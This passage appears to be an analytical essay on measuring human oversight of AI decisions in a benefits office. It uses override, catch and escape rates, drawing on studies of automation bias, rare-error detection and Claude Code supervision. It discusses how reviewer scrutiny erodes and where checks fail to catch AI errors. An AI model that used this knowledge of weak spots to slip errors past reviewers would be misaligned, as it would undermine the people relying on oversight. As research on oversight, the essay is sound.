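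Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that people typically make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms when targets are rare, which suggests that they stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. If reviewers respond the same way when a better AI makes errors rarer, their catch rate and false-override rate will both fall. Both changes lower the override rate and increase the gap, but only the lower catch rate lets more errors through.

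Some of these misses may come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can catch many of their mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. An office could try letting referees recall an approval for a few minutes after they sign it. But reading an appeal file is very different from searching an image, and a few more minutes won't help a referee who has misunderstood the evidence.

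It also matters how rare a particular kind of error is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, an AI with an error rate of 5 per cent could make one kind of mistake only once in a thousand drafts, and referees might be much worse at catching it than their overall catch rate suggests.

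Fewer errors can escape even when reviewers become less vigilant, if errors also become rarer. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, when 50 per cent of images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools, or 3.5 per cent of all images. When only 1 per cent contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent of the tools, but this was just 0.3 per cent of all images. In an office with those results, scrutiny would be eroding, because reviewers were catching a smaller share of comparable errors, yet far fewer errors would be getting through. The office shouldn't treat the fall in escaped errors as proof that its reviewers were still careful, or the lower catch rate as proof that its decisions had got worse.

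### Better AI and less effort

People may also check less because they have decided it isn't worth the effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. The recruiters were told to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, so he could score their decisions objectively against the candidates' test results from an international survey.

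Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with weaker AI. Those with weaker AI spent more time on each application, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and improved as they learned how to use the advice. More experienced recruiters accounted for these results. Their readiness to think for themselves helped them improve on the weaker AI's advice, but it made them less accurate when the AI was perfect, because any departure from its advice was then a mistake.

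Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. A recruiter can accept the AI's answer or put in effort to find the right one. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and the effort of checking takes away 0.1. If the AI's answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the recruiter checks and always gets the answer right. If the chance is 95 per cent, accepting the answer is worth 0.95 on average, more than the 0.9 from checking, so the recruiter accepts it and is wrong one time in 20. The better AI therefore makes the final decisions less accurate. An AI that was always right would make them perfect again, so accuracy first falls and then recovers as the AI improves.

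The recruiter in this example is still better off with the better AI, because the effort saved is worth more to the recruiter than the accuracy lost. The lower accuracy harms the employer only if the employer values a right answer more, relative to effort, than the recruiter does. The experiment also compared different people who had different AIs, so it does not show how the same reviewers change as their AI improves, which an office with a falling override rate would need to know.

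*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a weaker effect in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but their own judgement became only slightly less precise. Showing them the AI's exact assessment still did more good than harm. So a fall in effort, such as less time per case, isn't enough to tell how many more errors people will miss.

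### People who accept wrong suggestions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested people on questions that were also difficult for the AI. They chose questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had little confidence and showed 46 people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People adopted a suggestion 77 per cent of the time when the model's own answer was correct and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

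The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions in this analysis, or 62 per cent. If every adoption counts as accepting the AI's answer, participants overrode it about 33 per cent of the time, which leaves a gap of 29 percentage points. The participants had used the system for only about an hour, so an office can have a very wide gap from the first day, before anyone's attention has had time to decline.

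Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as over-reliance. Yet on questions the model got wrong, people who saw its suggestions were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for people working alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The suggestions therefore did not measurably lower accuracy on those questions. Most participants, who were members of the public, didn't know the answers, and a more attentive person with the same knowledge might have done no better. Specialists might have caught more of the model's errors.

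Which parts of the AI's work people see can also affect how well they catch its errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI fact-checker. On the cases where the fact-checker was least confident, showing its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong. People shown only its search results and selected evidence did about as well in those cases as people without help, and their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 per cent when the fact-checker was right.

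That advantage disappeared as people became more skilled. In a later round, people working without help got 83 per cent of all sentences right, up from 75 per cent in the first round. Seeing evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain cases, and the display with verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. An office that tested its review screen on new staff could therefore misjudge how the screen affects experienced staff.

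In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research on AI that gives people direct answers. People came to rely on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. This is closer to evidence of eroding scrutiny than a wide gap in a one-hour experiment is, although the article doesn't report how often people caught the errors. Experience with AI doesn't always make people less discerning. Von Felten and colleagues found that people's use of AI advice on diagnoses could become better calibrated over time if the AI had learned from balanced data.

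### Law students who caught most AI mistakes

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a task that resembles office work. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the lender or debt buyer can ask a court for a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County must then check that the documents meet over a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an AI assistant that recommends whether each of seven requirements is met and links its explanation to quotations and tables in the case file.

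Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then worked on 12 real cases each. Half of the students had help from an AI assistant. In an average case, they got 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements right than the unaided students and took about a quarter less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students would have got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

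Students who caught the assistant's mistakes probably also overrode some of its correct recommendations. The assistant was right in 87 per cent of cases about whether the date of the last payment was proven and the claim was still in time, and students using it were right in 88 per cent. If they caught more than half of its errors, they missed errors in fewer than 6.5 per cent of cases. The rest of their 12 per cent error rate, more than 5.5 per cent of cases, must have come from overriding correct recommendations. The gap would have been less than one point.

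The links to the evidence may have helped, since students could check a highlighted passage instead of searching a file of about 55 pages. Students also had up to ten minutes per case and a written checklist, while the court's research attorneys average four minutes. The study lasted only one session, so it doesn't show whether people would keep catching most mistakes after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should provide better evidence.

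### When checking stops paying

Sometimes an office should check less. A check pays for itself while

E × h × loss from an escaped error > cost of the check

Suppose an uncaught error costs $1,000, a check costs $10 and reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors. Checking then prevents an average loss per decision of $800 times the AI's error rate, so it saves money only if that rate is above 1.25 per cent. If the rate falls from 5 to 1.2 per cent, the office should stop checking, because each decision would cost $12.40 with checking ($10 for the check plus $2.40 for uncaught errors) and $12 without it.

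At that point the override rate falls to zero. The escape rate rises slightly, from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, because nobody catches the AI's few remaining errors. Reviewers have stopped checking, so the figures look like eroding scrutiny, but stopping is the right decision if the assumptions hold.

False overrides make checking less worthwhile. If reviewers override 1 per cent of correct decisions and each of these mistakes costs $200, the threshold rises to about 1.5 per cent. The threshold also rises when reviewers catch fewer errors. If they catch 35 per cent, it would be 2.9 per cent, so an office could use the results of careless review to justify abolishing review. Before doing that, the office should find out whether reviewers with more time or better evidence would catch enough errors to justify the expense.

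The office may also have a middle option. Suppose a quick check costs $4 and catches half of the errors. A full check costs $6 more and catches another 30 per cent of the errors, so the extra work is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 2 per cent. If the AI's error rate falls from 5 to 1.5 per cent, the office should switch to the quick check. Its catch rate will fall from 80 to 50 per cent, but its escape rate will also fall, from 1.0 to 0.75 per cent.

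A single threshold can be dangerous if some errors do much more harm than others. If wrongly cutting off a family's benefits causes $20,000 of harm, the $10 check is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.06 per cent. The office might sensibly stop checking small payment corrections but keep checking every denial. It would need to know the error rate for denials specifically, because the average across all decisions could be much lower or higher.

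### When reviewers have different interests

The office weighs the harm to claimants against the cost of a check, but its referees may weigh the trouble they would get into for missing an error against the effort of checking. Suppose a referee would pay $5 to avoid a tedious check and expects each missed error to bring trouble equivalent to losing $100 on average, since few are traced back. If a check catches 80 per cent of errors, it is worthwhile to the referee only when the AI's error rate is above 6.25 per cent.

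When the AI's error rate is between 1.25 and 6.25 per cent, the office wants the referee to check and the referee would prefer not to. If the AI improves from a 10 per cent error rate to 4 per cent, the referee has a reason to stop checking, although each $10 check would still save the office $32. A better AI could therefore lead rational people to check less, at a cost to the office.

Adding test drafts that are deliberately wrong can bring the two interests closer together. If the office adds three of them to every hundred real drafts, the share of wrong drafts that a referee sees rises from 4 to 6.8 per cent. If missing a test draft has the same consequences as missing a real error, the referee has a reason to check everything. The tests also let the office measure how often referees catch errors it has chosen in advance. But the higher rate of errors may help referees stay alert, so the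 office can't assume that they would do as well without the tests.

By contrast, a reviewer who is blamed for every escaped error, but never for delays or false overrides, will check too much and override too often. The gap might then be negative and the backlog enormous, even though the escape rate is low.

### People who supervise differently

Overrides may fall because people have moved their supervision to another point in the work. Anthropic interprets its Claude Code data this way. New users are more likely to approve each action before the agent takes it. Experienced users more often let it work without asking for approval and interrupt when they want to change something, which explains how automatic approval and interruptions can both increase with experience.

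The size of the change is open to interpretation. Interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, an increase of about 80 per cent, but experienced users still let about 91 turns in 100 run uninterrupted. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder summarises the same study by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

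The amount of work in a turn also varies. Anthropic reports that, among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code works before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If experienced users' turns take twice as long as less experienced users', their 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be slightly fewer per hour of work than the other group's 5. The published interruption rates by experience don't show whether their turns are longer.

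The bigger omission is an independent measure of errors. Suppose experienced users interrupt 9 turns in 100, and 8 of those interruptions catch a mistake. If the agent made a mistake in 10 of the 100 turns, users caught 80 per cent of them. If users had set it harder tasks and it made mistakes in 30, they caught 27 per cent. The interruption rate is the same in both cases. Somebody would have to check a random sample of finished work, including turns nobody interrupted, to find out which case is closer to the truth.

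Researchers should also record when people caught each mistake in the sample. Refusing permission stops an agent from deleting a file, but an interruption may come after the file is deleted. The delay may hardly matter if the agent only drafts code that a colleague will review later. So experienced users could be supervising efficiently in one kind of work but intervening dangerously late in another.

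### Three views of a low override rate

Some managers and auditors might treat a very low override rate as a warning in itself, because most offices already have that figure and would have to wait months for an error rate. A very low rate can also be strong evidence of a problem. If an AI is wrong at least 5 per cent of the time and reviewers catch at least half of its errors, the chance that they override none of 300 decisions is at most about 1 in 2,000. An office that knows even roughly how often its AI is wrong should investigate if that happens.

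The Los Angeles court is a real example, though its reviewers were checking creditors' requests rather than an AI's output. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to require rejection. If the court's reviewers had a 50 per cent chance of noticing each one, they would miss all six only about once in 64 times. The absence of rejections was a good reason to look closer, but it took the audit to establish that some requests should have been rejected.

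A low override rate can also raise a question of accountability. Spatola argues that governments confuse having a person in the process with having that person exercise judgement. He cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who say the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort decisions that people supposedly control. A claimant who was promised a human decision has arguably not received one if the official approves everything the AI recommends, even if the AI is always right.

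But none of this is a reason for an office to set a minimum override rate. Referees could meet the target by rejecting drafts at random, and if the AI is usually right, most of those rejections would be mistakes. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect an AI's failures after repeated exposure to it, which would measure their catch rate directly.

The opposite view is that people should rarely override a good AI, and Agarwal and colleagues' results are the best support for it. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were still less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Letting the AI decide those cases and leaving the uncertain ones to people worked best. The researchers then estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy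 still gave people some cases, but it was barely more accurate than full automation.

People may also have few opportunities to correct a strong AI. The AI got about 31 per cent of Xu and colleagues' full set of questions wrong. Questions that it got wrong but most people working alone got right made up only 8.9 per cent of the set. Even if people had overridden the AI on exactly those questions, they would have caught less than a third of its errors. Requiring more overrides than that would mostly have added mistakes.

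These experiments don't justify ignoring a widening gap in a benefits office. Their participants were members of the public who answered questions with known answers and had neither access to a claimant nor years of experience with the rules. Jain and colleagues' results also show that people can improve accuracy when they get the right cases. Their AI fact-checker was 87.7 per cent accurate alone, and 91.3 per cent when groups of people who had seen its evidence decided the cases where its confidence was low. High AI accuracy explains why overrides are rare, but not why reviewers would catch a smaller share of the same errors than they did last year.

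A third view is that the override rate is a distraction and only the catch rate and escape rate matter. The escape rate is the closest measure of the errors that reach claimants, and the catch rate measures how much reviewers do to stop them. Both can differ between situations with the same override rate, and neither improves when reviewers reject drafts at random, unless they happen to catch errors.

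This is the best of the three views, but it leaves out false overrides. A referee who rejected every draft would have a perfect catch rate and no escapes but be useless as a check on the AI. The office therefore needs the false-override rate too, and it should compare catch rates only for errors that are similarly hard to spot. Since these measurements are slow and expensive, a sharp change in the override rate still helps the office decide when to measure again.
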